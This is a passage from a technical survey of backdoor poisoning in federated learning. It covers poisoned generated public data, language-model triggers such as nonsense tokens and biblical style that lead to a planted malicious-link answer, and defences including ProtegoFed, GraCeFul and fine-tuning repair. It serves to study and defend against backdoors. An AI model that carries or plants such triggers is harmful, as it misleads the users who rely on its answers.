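Distillation can also replace the averaging of weights. In federated distillation, all clients share a public dataset in addition to having their own private data. *Who to Trust?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Each client trains on its private data, predicts the labels of the public samples and sends only those predictions to the server. The server combines the predictions into soft labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, and the models train on these labels. Because clients don't exchange weights, their models can have different architectures.

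Sharing predictions instead of weights limits a malicious client, because each prediction has to be a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The client can't send an enormous vector, which it could do if the server averaged weights. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) uses this argument for its own method. Research on attacks has mostly studied false predictions from malicious clients, as in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024). *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the public data comes from the same distribution as the honest clients' data. If someone has poisoned the public dataset, the second assumption fails for every client at once.

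Li, Wu and Wang (2023) tested that case in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. The clients first trained on a labelled public dataset from a compromised generator, then on their own clean data. They then repeatedly exchanged predictions on the public samples and trained towards the average prediction. In the poisoned dataset, 20% of the samples in each non-target class had the trigger and the wrong label. The table shows attack success rates for clients with different data and architectures. In the comparison with one poisoned client, the public data contained the trigger only with correct labels.

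| Task | Poisoned public data, 50 clients | Poisoned public data, 5 clients | One poisoned client out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| News | 72.2% | 19.8% | 41.9% |
| Photographs | 83.8% | 87.4% | 8.1% |

The attack mostly failed on news items with five clients, although the paper calls it effective across settings. When all five clients used the same architecture, the success rate on news was 76%, so the results seem to vary a lot. On photographs, clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

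In further tests on photographs with five clients, a 5% poisoning rate was enough for a success rate of around 75%. Using only a fifth of the public data in each round, which saves communication, reduced the success rate by at most 12 percentage points.

Li and colleagues say that exchanging predictions reinforces the backdoor, though "maintains" might be more accurate. Clients that have partly forgotten the backdoor move back towards the average prediction, and seeing the trigger in every round keeps the association in use. But training towards that average doesn't obviously make the backdoor stronger in it.

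### Poison that returns in every round

In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, the server also uses the poisoned data's labels each time it trains on that data. It pre-trains on the synthetic data and averages the clients' weights as usual, but then trains the averaged model on the same synthetic data again. The loss in this last step gives a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$ to the dataset's labels and 0.8 to the clients' combined predictions.

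To separate the two uses, Li and colleagues ran a version with clean pre-training and poisoned data only in the later training. The attack took 40 rounds to reach an 80% success rate. When both stages used poisoned data, the rate stayed above 80% throughout.

A simplified calculation shows how the labels can gradually win. Let $q$ be the probability that the clients' combined prediction gives to the attacker's label on a triggered sample. If the server fits its training target perfectly, its new model gives that label a probability of

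$$0.2 + 0.8\,q$$

Clean clients start at $q = 0$. If local training did not weaken the backdoor, the probability would go from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the model would predict the attacker's label from the fourth round. If local training instead keeps only a fraction $d$ of the probability each round, the probability levels off at $0.2/(1-0.8d)$, which is above one half only if $d$ is above 0.75. Clean training can therefore stop the backdoor from succeeding if it removes more than a quarter of the probability per round.

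The calculation also implies that a larger $\alpha$ should help the attacker, but in the experiments, raising it above 0.6 reduced the success rate from 85% to 65%. Li and colleagues don't explain why.

If the public data has no labels, $\alpha$ is effectively zero and $q$ stays at 0. Clean clients ignore the trigger and supply the correct label, so mislabelled poison shouldn't plant a backdoor. This holds only if the clients haven't already learned from the poisoned labels.

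Li and colleagues then tested seven defences. These are the results for photographs with ten clients, where accuracy loss means the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Defence | ASR, similar client data | Accuracy loss | ASR, different client data | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | – | 92.1% | – |
| Limiting the size of updates | 72.4% | 3.1 | 71.1% | 0.7 |
| Limiting size and adding noise | 80.2% | 15.3 | 69.3% | 18.5 |
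| Krum | 93.4% | 1.7 | 83.7% | 44.4 |
| ClipCluster | 92.8% | 0.5 | 89.4% | 0.3 |
| SignGuard | 92.8% | 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.2 |
| RFOUT | 92.8% | 0.0 | 90.4% | 0.3 |
| Pruning after training | 84.8% | 0.6 | 63.0% | 0.7 |

Krum, ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT, which all look for suspicious client updates, did almost nothing against the backdoor when clients' data was similar. Krum also ruined the model when clients' data differed. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean data doesn't activate, worked best when clients' data differed, perhaps because it ran after the last round, when the server could no longer put the backdoor back.

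The test was harsh on the other six defences because they act on the clients' updates, and in every round the server trained on poisoned data afterwards. Even a defence that removed the whole backdoor during averaging would have had to remove it again in the next round. The results show that checking clients can't protect the model if the server keeps using poisoned data.

### Poison with correct labels

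All three studies by Li's group used wrong labels, but in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues tested an image generator that labels every picture correctly and adds a faint trigger to those of one class. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the trigger with that class. They did not test federated learning, but a server that pre-trains on generated pictures could have the same problem.

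When Lu and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on small photographs, the attack success rate in the resulting classifiers ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%. Modifying an existing generator was harder. Simple fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, gave a success rate of only 2.5% in one test, because the model compresses pictures and smooths out fine patterns. The researchers then found ways to make the trigger survive.

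Servers already filter generated data, though mostly for quality. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning*, Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026) keep a generated picture only if it matches its class and a classifier's confidence in its prediction is high enough. With a clean classifier, this check would probably reject a dog labelled as a cat, but it would be unlikely to reject a correctly labelled picture because of a faint pattern.

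### What the server can inspect

When poisoned samples are scattered across clients, the server can't inspect them, and each client sees only its own share. Here the server has the whole suspect dataset and can check it before training, so secure aggregation doesn't interfere. Because the samples are synthetic, the server can usually show them to outside reviewers.

Even a small manual check would probably have exposed the text attacks by Li's group. If 10% of the samples have the trigger and a wrong label, a random 50 will include at least one of them over 99% of the time. A single wrong label could be the generator's mistake, but a reviewer who read 300 samples would find about 30 that end in the same odd string. At 1% poison, 50 samples would include a poisoned one only about 40% of the time. Correctly labelled poison is harder to find because a reviewer would have to notice the pattern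 itself, perhaps by comparing generated pictures with real ones from the same class.

In federated distillation, the clients may also have the public dataset, in which case they can check it themselves. A published hash would help only if the owner was honest and someone altered the dataset in transit. *Dark Distillation* (2025) studies this case for condensed training sets.

The server has much less to inspect if it downloads a finished model or a set of LoRA matrices instead of generating data. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often merge them into a model after only a quick check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden backdoors are hard to find by inspecting LoRA weights directly and can survive a merge with another adapter. The server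 then has to test how the model behaves without knowing the trigger.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues offer a way to do this while the model is in use. They train a second copy of the suspect model on samples with random labels. The copy's confidence drops on ordinary inputs but stays very high on triggered ones, so the system can reject any input on which the copy's confidence is unusually high. On BERT fine-tuned with LoRA, this reduced the attack success rate for a rare-word trigger from 99.7% to 7.9%, and clean accuracy from 92% to 90%. With a sentence as the trigger, the attack success rate was still 17.8% and clean accuracy fell by six points. The method assumes that the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it would need changes for a model that writes free text.

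All these checks require an honest server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server plants the backdoor, so only the clients could test the model they receive.

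## Experiments on filtering poisoned samples inside each client

When poison is scattered through clients' private records, excluding the affected clients would discard far more clean samples than poisoned ones. Some newer defences therefore have each client filter its own samples before training.

Most sample filters are designed for one party that holds the whole dataset. They usually look for a group of samples that differ from the rest in the same way, and a group of only a dozen is hard to recognise. The main experiment on federated filtering splits the roughly 3,400 training questions in WebQA, a question-answering dataset, among 25 clients, so each client has 136 questions, about 13 of them poisoned.

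### Three filters designed for central training

ONION looks for words that don't belong by deleting each word of a text in turn and measuring how much the text's perplexity changes under a small language model such as GPT-2. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that a meaningless word inserted at random raises perplexity considerably, so a large change when a word is deleted is suspicious. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) points out that ONION is less useful when the trigger is a sentence structure, because no single word is out of place.

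CUBE trains the model on the suspect data for one pass, records the model's last hidden state (its internal summary of the text) for each sample, clusters these states and discards the outliers. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested CUBE centrally on four question-answering datasets. With Llama-2-7B, CUBE found every poisoned sample but also discarded many clean ones, including about a third of the clean samples in one test on FreebaseQA.

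Their own filter, GraCeFul, needs no training pass. It computes each sample's gradient in the model's output layer and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slowest 1/64 of the components and compresses them to 32 numbers per sample. Then it divides the samples into two clusters and discards the smaller. In a test on CoQA, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114.

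Zhao and colleagues ran all three filters inside 25 clients when they tested their own method, ProtegoFed. CUBE's recall (the share of poisoned samples it finds) fell from 100% to zero in every test with evenly divided data. They suggest that 136 or 200 samples are too few to train the model whose hidden states CUBE compares.

GraCeFul did better, but still lost a lot of its accuracy. The table gives its results on Vicuna-7B with nonsense tokens as the trigger. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

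| Dataset | Recall, central | Recall, 25 clients | F1, central | F1, 25 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5% | 67.7% | 93.9% | 32.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| CoQA | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 57.6% |
| NQ | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 86.8% |

The number of samples can't be the only reason GraCeFul's miss rate varies between datasets. Clients had 200 samples each from FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, yet GraCeFul missed no poisoned samples on FreebaseQA and 12% of those on CoQA.

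ONION failed even though it examines each text separately and so shouldn't be affected by small datasets. When a question contained several nonsense tokens, ONION removed at most one of them, and it often removed words that the question needed. On WebQA, clean accuracy fell from 46% to 10% while the attack success rate stayed at 95%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, ONION flagged 70% to 88% of the poisoned samples, but deleting a few words didn't change the style. On FreebaseQA, the attack success rate was 99.9% with or without ONION.

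### How much poison can a filter miss?

Recall and F1 together show how many poisoned samples GraCeFul missed and how many clean ones it threw away. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned samples missed | Clean samples removed | Poison in the remaining data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, nonsense tokens | 105 of 325 | 811 of 3,075 | 4.4% | 79.72% |
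| CoQA, biblical style | 81 of 500 | 532 of 4,500 | 2.0% | 93.78% |
| CoQA, nonsense tokens | 60 of 500 | 589 of 4,500 | 1.5% | 1.39% |
| NQ, nonsense tokens | 22 of 500 | 123 of 4,500 | 0.5% | 1.05% |

On CoQA, filtering out 88% of one kind of poisoned sample almost eliminated the backdoor, but filtering out 84% of another kind hardly weakened it. Removing clean samples makes the problem worse, because the missed poisoned samples then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

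Poisoning even about 1% of the training data can be enough to implant a backdoor. In *IndexGuard*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) poisoned 5% of the data at two of ten clients, which is 1% of all the data if the clients are equally large. On a task of sorting news by topic, the attack success rate approached 100% within 30 rounds. Those two clients were attackers that deliberately trained on a mixture of clean and triggered samples, so an honest client with the same data might do less harm. Still, finding nine tenths of the poison doesn't guarantee much protection.

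### How ProtegoFed works

ProtegoFed gives each client some information about what other clients' clean data looks like, without any client sharing a sample. The clients run it once, before the first round of training:

1. The server sends out the starting model. Each client computes a separate gradient for every one of its samples, using only the LoRA matrix $B$ of one component in the last layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters and rank 4, this gradient has 16,384 numbers, compared with 131 million in the output layer that GraCeFul uses.
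2. The client applies the cosine transform to each gradient.
3. It reduces each result to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar samples close together.
4. It clusters the samples in two ways. Hierarchical clustering always produces two clusters, while a second method, HDBSCAN, chooses the number itself. The client keeps whichever result separates the clusters better.
5. It averages the transformed gradients in its largest cluster and sends this average, called a centroid, to the server.
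6. The server clusters the centroids, takes the largest group and averages it. It sends the resulting global centroid to all clients.
7. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as if it were one more sample and clusters again. It trains only on the samples that end up in the same cluster as the global centroid.

In step 5, the client has to go back to the full 16,384 numbers because each client runs UMAP separately. The same position on two clients' maps can mean different things, so the server couldn't compare two-dimensional centroids.

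Step 4 uses the silhouette score to judge the clusters. For one sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all samples. With $a=1$ and $b=4$ it is 0.75, which indicates well-separated clusters. With $a=3$ and $b=3.5$ it is 0.14, and the division is close to arbitrary. If one method scores below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, the client treats all its data as clean. GraCeFul has no such check. It always discards its smaller cluster, even when nothing is poisoned.

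Suppose that 90 of a client's 136 samples are poisoned. Its largest cluster is then the poisoned one, so a client working alone would keep the poisoned samples and drop the clean ones. Here, the client sends that cluster's centroid to the server, which excludes it as an outlier if most clients send clean centroids. The global centroid then falls among the client's 46 clean samples, so the client keeps those and drops the 90 poisoned ones.

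### Why the gradients of poisoned samples stand apart

Zhao and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues before them, explain the separation through frequency. A backdoor connects any input containing the trigger with one planted output, which is a much simpler rule than the many links between questions and answers learned in ordinary training. Networks tend to learn simple, slowly varying (low-frequency) patterns first, and earlier studies found that they learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks. The gradients of poisoned samples should therefore look different from those of clean samples after a cosine transform.

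The explanation is plausible, but how quickly a model's output changes with its input is a different kind of frequency from how quickly the numbers change along the rows and columns of a weight matrix. The order of those rows and columns is largely arbitrary.

ProtegoFed also keeps all the components of the transform, and a complete cosine transform, suitably scaled, preserves the distances between points. In two dimensions it turns $(a, b)$ into $\big((a+b)/\sqrt2,\ (a-b)/\sqrt2\big)$. The points (3, 1) and (3, 2) become roughly (2.83, 1.41) and (3.54, 0.71), but remain exactly 1 apart. Clustering depends on distances, so the clusters should be much the same without the transform. The transform can make a difference in GraCeFul, which discards 63/64 of the components. However, Wu and colleagues compared their transformed gradients with CUBE's hidden states, not with untransformed gradients,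 so the transform's benefit remains unclear there too.

A simpler reason for the separation is the planted text. In all the tests, the poisoned answer is the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. Correct answers in these datasets average about five tokens, so the planted part is longer than the answer. Every poisoned sample trains the model to produce the same unexpected words, which probably dominate the sample's gradient. The four kinds of poison differ in their triggers but all plant this same sentence. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a backdoor whose output looks like an ordinary answer, such as one that changes a single fact.

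The choice of LoRA matrix also matters, for a reason that follows from the algebra. If $G$ is the gradient for the combined matrix $W_0 + BA$, then apart from a constant factor

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G$$

$B$ is zero when training begins, so the gradient for $A$ is zero for every sample, and clustering these gradients cannot separate clean samples from poisoned ones. In the WebQA test, clustering the gradients for $A$ flagged 37% of the poisoned samples and about 42% of the clean ones (inferred from the F1 score), which is no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to $A$'s random starting values. Clustering the gradients for $B$ gave a recall of 28% in the first layer, 82% in the middle of the model and 100% in the last layer, which agrees with earlier findings that deeper layers separate clean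 and poisoned samples better.

### Twenty-five clients, all with poison

In the main test, all 25 clients were affected, each with 10% of its data poisoned. Krum and FreqFed had failed in Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments once more than half of the clients were affected. The test used the WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ datasets and four triggers: nonsense tokens, a sentence about a film, a combination of words in two parts of the prompt, and a biblical style.

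ProtegoFed reduced the attack success rate to 0.00% in all 16 combinations. The table shows one test that is typical of many others (nonsense tokens on WebQA) and four that are less typical. Figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | None | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FreqFed | FoundationFL | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, nonsense tokens | 98.08 | 96.75 | 97.29 | 97.05 | 98.23 | 89.71 | 79.72 | 0.00 |
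| WebQA, words in two places | 21.46 | 13.24 | 9.84 | 19.10 | 6.25 | 46.21 | 30.29 | 0.00 |
| FreebaseQA, sentence | 94.25 | 92.05 | 94.30 | 94.85 | 96.75 | 15.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CoQA, biblical style | 99.80 | 99.20 | 22.09 | 99.60 | 99.40 | 19.88 | 93.78 | 0.00 |
| NQ, biblical style | 99.30 | 18.87 | 9.09 | 8.25 | 20.25 | 7.70 | 10.35 | 0.00 |

The aggregation rules mostly had no effect, as one would expect when no client is clean. But on NQ with the biblical style, all five rules cut the attack success rate to about 20% or less. The style alone can't explain this, since the same rules had no effect on it with WebQA or FreebaseQA. On CoQA the median reduced the rate to 22% while the trimmed mean left it near 100%, although the two rules usually behave alike. The paper doesn't explain these exceptions. Some may be due to chance, since the table gives one figure per test and no measure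 of variation between runs. The abstract's claim that existing defences are ineffective against scattered poison is broadly right, but too strong for style triggers.

The two-part trigger on WebQA is also a weak test of any defence, because it worked only 21% of the time with none.

ProtegoFed found all the poisoned samples in 14 of the 16 tests, 99.4% in another and 92% in the test with the two-part trigger on WebQA. The 92% figure comes from the paper's table, but the text gives a recall of 99.08% for the same test. ProtegoFed's F1 scores ranged from 83% to 100%, so it sometimes discarded clean samples too, but clean accuracy stayed close to the undefended level and exceeded it in nine tests.

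The method also eliminated the backdoor on eight other models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-2-70B, in a test on FreebaseQA. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it found only 94.8% of the poisoned samples and discarded about 9% of the clean ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model, clean accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.9% after filtering. That is a far larger gain than removing a tenth of the data should produce, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

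Filtering took little time. On WebQA, clustering took about 12 seconds on the clients, and the remaining steps took less than one second. The 100 rounds of training then took less time than without the filter because there was less data.

### Clean datasets and unevenly spread poison

A federation usually runs a filter without knowing whether its data is poisoned, so the filter's effect on clean data matters. When Zhao and colleagues ran ProtegoFed on clean data, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on the four datasets. This is a small loss in return for protection against a backdoor, though it occurs even if nobody has attacked.

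They then varied the poison ratio between clients. When each client's ratio was random, between 0 and 40%, ProtegoFed still found at least 98% of the poison in each test. It did almost as well in a more uneven distribution, where some clients had mostly poisoned data. Without steps 6 and 7, it found only about half of the poison in that distribution, so the global centroid helps.

The silhouette checks mainly protect clean samples. In the most uneven distribution, the full method had an average F1 score of 83%, compared with 72% without the thresholds and 60% when clients used only HDBSCAN. But it averaged only 68% on NQ, where roughly half of the samples it removed were clean.

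The poison varied most in these tests. All the clients' samples came from the same public dataset, so clean samples on one client looked much like clean samples on another. If a hospital and a bank trained a model together, their clean centroids could be far apart. The server would use the larger group to represent clean data, and a client outside that group might discard clean samples.

A client can also have a small group of unusual but genuine samples. If 13 of its 136 questions were in Welsh and the rest in English, the Welsh ones could well form a tight cluster away from the global centroid. ProtegoFed would presumably drop them, and an accuracy test in English wouldn't reveal their removal. Farhadkhani and colleagues' lower bound depends on the same difficulty of telling rare samples from corrupt ones.

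At the other extreme, the poison may be too sparse to form a visible cluster. In the earlier example, 250 poisoned samples divided among 25 clients give each client ten bad samples out of 10,000, or 0.1%, far below the 10% in the main test. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) tested sparse poison centrally, on 10,000 samples from a translation dataset. As the share of poison fell from 5% to 1%, a filter that used only clustering mistakenly flagged many more clean samples. Comparing samples with a reference first, and clustering only the suspicious ones, avoided this. The filter in that study clustered samples by their words, and clustering by gradients might work better, but the result is a reason to doubt that a method tested at 10% works at 0.1%.

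### When poisoned centroids form the largest group

Unlike many filters, ProtegoFed can handle a client whose data is mostly poisoned. But it works only if clean data forms the largest group of centroids, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when poisoned data dominates every client.

The paper also reports a test in which 60% of the clients had 70% poisoned data and the other 40% had 10%. ProtegoFed found 98.8% of the poison, compared with 11% without the server's correction. The mostly poisoned clients were divided equally between two attackers with different triggers and outputs, so the clean group was still the largest. With ten clients, the server would receive four clean centroids and three from each attacker's victims. The test therefore does not show that ProtegoFed would work if a single attacker had poisoned the same 60% of clients.

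If a single source had poisoned all six clients, their centroids would probably form one group of six, and the global centroid would be poisoned. Every client would then keep the samples that resemble that centroid. The six would train on their poisoned 70%, and the four cleaner clients would keep their poisoned 10% and discard the clean 90%, so almost all the remaining training data would be poisoned. Zhao and colleagues didn't report this version of the test, which fits a shared upstream source better because such a source gives every client the same trigger.

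Two attackers with different triggers are also less dangerous to begin with. Dogani and colleagues compared three attackers out of ten sharing one trigger with three using different triggers. The shared trigger worked nearly 99% of the time by round nine, while the separate triggers averaged 33% after ten rounds.

Still, this failure occurs only if the same source poisons more than half of the samples at a majority of clients. Through the web datasets described earlier, an attacker would control a few per cent of samples at most. A client could reach 50% if it bought nearly all its data from one vendor and most of that vendor's samples were poisoned, but someone would probably notice that much poisoning.

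### Combining the filter with a check on updates

A client-side filter depends on clients running it. Zhao and colleagues tested settings where 10% to 40% of the clients were malicious, skipped the filter and sent centroids of poisoned samples to mislead the server. The honest clients still found at least 99.5% of their own poisoned samples. But the malicious clients' updates carried the backdoor, and the attack success rate was 40% when 40% of the clients were malicious.

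With FreqFed alone, the rate stayed at about 98% because the honest clients held poisoned data too. Using ProtegoFed on the clients and FreqFed on the server brought the rate to zero. This is good evidence that the two kinds of defence complement each other. Filtering makes the honest clients' updates clean, which restores the clean majority that FreqFed needs. This suggests that a federation with both honest and malicious clients should filter samples before choosing an aggregation rule.

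Filtering samples can't remove a backdoor that was already in the starting model. It might also work less well in that case, because a model that already gives the planted answer has little left to learn from a poisoned sample, so the sample's gradient may be small and look ordinary.

### What the theorem and the adaptive test establish

*ProtegoFed* includes a theorem that federated training on the filtered data approaches the best model for that data, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training steps. The proof doesn't cover how many poisoned samples the filter finds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors. If the filter misses some poison, the best model for the remaining data may include the backdoor, in which case training approaches a backdoored model. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which a language model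 doesn't have.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ProtegoFed on poison designed to resemble clean samples. It found only 62% of the poisoned samples, but the attack's success rate was 0.75% even without a defence, so the test is little evidence of how the filter would handle a working attack of this kind. They argue that poison can't both evade the filter and plant an effective backdoor, but one unsuccessful attempt is weak support for such a general claim.

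### What a centroid may reveal

Clients send centroids instead of individual gradients because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a training sample from its gradient. Zhao and colleagues point out that a centroid doesn't correspond to any real sample, but an average can still reveal something about the data behind it.

The cosine transform is reversible, and the average of transformed gradients is the transform of the average gradient. A server that receives a centroid can therefore reverse the transform to get the client's average gradient for one small matrix. If the server already sees each client's updates, it learns little from this. Under secure aggregation, however, the centroids reveal information about individual clients that the masking was meant to hide. Averaging over 120 samples offers some protection, but a client with five samples would have much less. The paper doesn't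 measure how much anyone could recover.

Dogani and colleagues start from this conflict, noting that honest clients may train on poisoned collections and that most defences need to see each client's values. In IndexGuard, each client sends only a list of the positions in its LoRA matrices that changed most. The server excludes clients whose lists indicate a shared backdoor and combines the remaining updates with secure aggregation. A list reveals less than a centroid does, although Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that it still leaks some information. But IndexGuard excludes whole clients, and it works because poisoned clients' lists overlap more with one another than with clean clients' lists. If every client held the same poison, there would be no clean lists to compare.

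ProtegoFed's centroids could perhaps go through secure aggregation too, using Pillutla and colleagues' procedure for the geometric median, though nobody seems to have tried this. It would tolerate poisoned centroids from fewer than half of the clients, but would lose ProtegoFed's advantage when two attackers split a majority of the clients between them.

### Evaluations by other researchers

The published results for ProtegoFed appear to come only from the group that designed it, which also developed GraCeFul. Later work has paid more attention to GraCeFul. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes another gradient-based filter, treats GraCeFul as the current state of the art and also compares its filter with CUBE, ONION and a method that checks outputs. These tests use central training on Llama-2-7B and do not include ProtegoFed. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance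 for Large Language Models* describes GraCeFul as unstable against word triggers and combinations of them. That description fits GraCeFul's poor results with 25 clients better than its nearly perfect results in central training.

Another group's work also supports the general idea of filtering inside clients. In *FL-PBM* (2026), each client filters its pictures before training. It adds a harmless marker to pictures of every class to create reference points, groups the pictures with a mixture model and checks the groups with silhouette scores. It deletes the clearly abnormal pictures and blurs suspicious regions in borderline ones, so it can keep using pictures that a stricter filter would discard. Text has no equally gentle equivalent of blurring, as ONION's damage to the WebQA questions shows.

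An independent test of ProtegoFed would be most informative if the clients' clean data really differed, the poisoning rate were well below 2%, and the planted outputs resembled normal answers. The existing experiments are strong evidence that clients should inspect their samples, but weaker evidence that ProtegoFed's filter would find the poison in a real federation.

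## Experiments on repairing the trained model and tracing the source

Filtering samples before training can miss some of the poison, and it can't remove a backdoor already in the starting model. A federation may therefore learn of a backdoor only after training, perhaps because a user notices a strange answer. It can then try to repair the model, or trace the poison to its source and retrain without it. These methods depend less on most updates having been clean, but nearly all of them need some clean data.

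### Pruning inactive neurons

Some neurons in a backdoored network respond mainly to the trigger and stay almost inactive on clean inputs. In federated pruning, each client runs the trained model on its own samples and reports the least active neurons to the server. The server combines these reports and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop.

The reports are useful only if the clients' samples are clean. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and another's is 1 only for pictures of the digit 7, which make up 5% of a client's data. On clean data their average activations are 0 and 0.05, so the server removes the trigger's neuron first. If 10% of the client's samples contain the trigger, the averages are about 0.1 and 0.05, so the server removes the neuron for 7s first. When most clients are affected, pruning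 could damage the model and leave the backdoor in place.

When Li and colleagues tested pruning against a poisoned generator, it only partly removed the backdoor. Their clients were honest and held clean data, so the test doesn't show how pruning would work with affected clients. Fenaux and colleagues argue that pruning, even combined with fine-tuning, removes only weakly planted backdoors, because an attacker can enlarge its updates until pruning the backdoor would ruin the model. Affected clients don't enlarge their updates, but they may still plant a strong backdoor by training on the same poison for many rounds.

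### Reconstructing the trigger

FLIP, a 2023 defence, works during training. Each client looks for a small change to its inputs that makes the current model give the same label to almost all of them. The client adds this reconstructed trigger to some of its samples, keeps their correct labels and trains on them along with its ordinary data. The server then averages the updates as usual.

In the earlier linear model, with $w = 1$ and $v = 2$, a client with clean data would find that setting $t$ to 1 turns every answer into 1. If the client then trains the model on inputs with $t = 1$ and their correct answers, $v$ returns to 0 and the backdoor disappears.

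FLIP's guarantee that this lowers the attack success rate requires the reconstructed trigger to be close to the real one. The published tests used malicious clients, so for affected clients it would also have to be true that the correctly labelled samples outweigh the poisoned ones. Suppose a client has ten poisoned samples with $x = -1$ and the label 1, and adds the trigger to $k$ clean samples with $x = -1$ and the label −1. The linear model's best score on such an input is then the average label,

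$$\frac{10-k}{10+k}$$

This is negative, and the answer is correct, when $k$ is above 10. The same calculation applies to every client, so in principle the method could work even if all of them are affected. In practice the search is difficult. An image can be changed gradually until the label flips, but a text trigger may be any word or a writing style, and a language model has no fixed list of labels to test.

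### Shadow learning

Even a good filter lets a few poisoned updates through, and their effect accumulates over many rounds. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* calls this backdoor leakage. As a result, in its experiments on handwritten characters, the attack success rate eventually approached 100% with every existing defence it compared. This matters for federations that keep training as new data arrives.

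The paper's remedy, shadow learning, uses two models:

1. The server trains a backbone model on updates from all the clients, without any defence. This model is good at the ordinary task but may have a backdoor.
2. Each client runs the backbone on its samples with the suspected target label, averages the model's internal representations of them and sends the average to the server.
3. The server excludes clients whose averages are outliers and trains a shadow model from scratch on updates from the rest.
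4. It stops training the shadow model as soon as accuracy on the target label levels off, before the remaining poison has had much effect. When the data changes, it starts a new one.
5. In use, the backbone classifies each input first. If it predicts the target label, the shadow model makes the final decision.

For example, if an attacker wants stop signs with a sticker to be classified as yield signs, only signs that the backbone labels "yield" go to the shadow model. If the server doesn't know the target label, it can train a shadow model for each candidate label and keep those for which clean and suspicious clients differ most.

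Shadow learning reduced the attack success rate on handwritten characters by 95% to 99%, with little loss of accuracy. Malicious clients in this threat model could choose any data but had to train on it correctly, so they sent the server the same kind of update as affected clients would. However, the defence assumes an upper limit on the share of malicious clients in each round. Stopping early also works only if this share is small, because with more malicious clients the model learned the backdoor before the ordinary task.

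Looking only at samples with the target label makes scattered poison easier to detect. Suppose a client has 100 samples in ten equally common classes, and someone replaces ten from other classes with poisoned samples labelled "yield". Poison makes up 10% of the client's data but half of its 20 "yield" samples, so it shifts their average a lot. The server could then distinguish this client from a clean one, whose average would not shift. If every client has the same poison, all the averages shift and the server has no clean group to train the shadow model on.

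The paper also proves that the filter greatly reduces the share of poisoned clients if the clean and poisoned representations follow Gaussian distributions that are far enough apart. For affected clients, this distance would have to remain large after averaging with clean samples. In instruction tuning, the attacker's output may be a sentence, so the method would also need a substitute for the target label.

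### Fine-tuning after training

Clients can also fine-tune the finished model on their own data before using it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tested this on a backdoor planted by a malicious server. The model answered medical questions, and when a question ended with a request for a clinic, it recommended the attacker's clinic. The trigger was an ordinary request rather than a rare string. The researchers had trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, not just LoRA matrices. In each step of the repair, a client trained on five clean question-answer pairs.

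| Fine-tuning steps | Questions and answers used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 200 | 42% |
| 60 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 8% |

The backdoor hardly weakened in the first 20 steps and then faded quickly, so a client that stopped early would have gained little. The paper suggests that clean training overwrites a trigger with an ordinary meaning more easily than a rare word. It doesn't test a rare word for comparison or report how the fine-tuning affected clean answers.

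The clients in this experiment were honest and had clean data. If 10% of their data had been poisoned, about 50 of the 500 fine-tuning samples would have trained the backdoor into the model again. The result applies better when clients with clean data inherit a backdoor from upstream, but even then it may be too optimistic. The server planted this backdoor in one short round of training just before releasing the model, and a backdoor from pre-training may be more firmly established. Most federated instruction tuning also uses LoRA, which left backdoors in the frozen weights almost intact in experiments by Zhao, Gan and colleagues.

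### Combining defences in "Hammer and Anvil"

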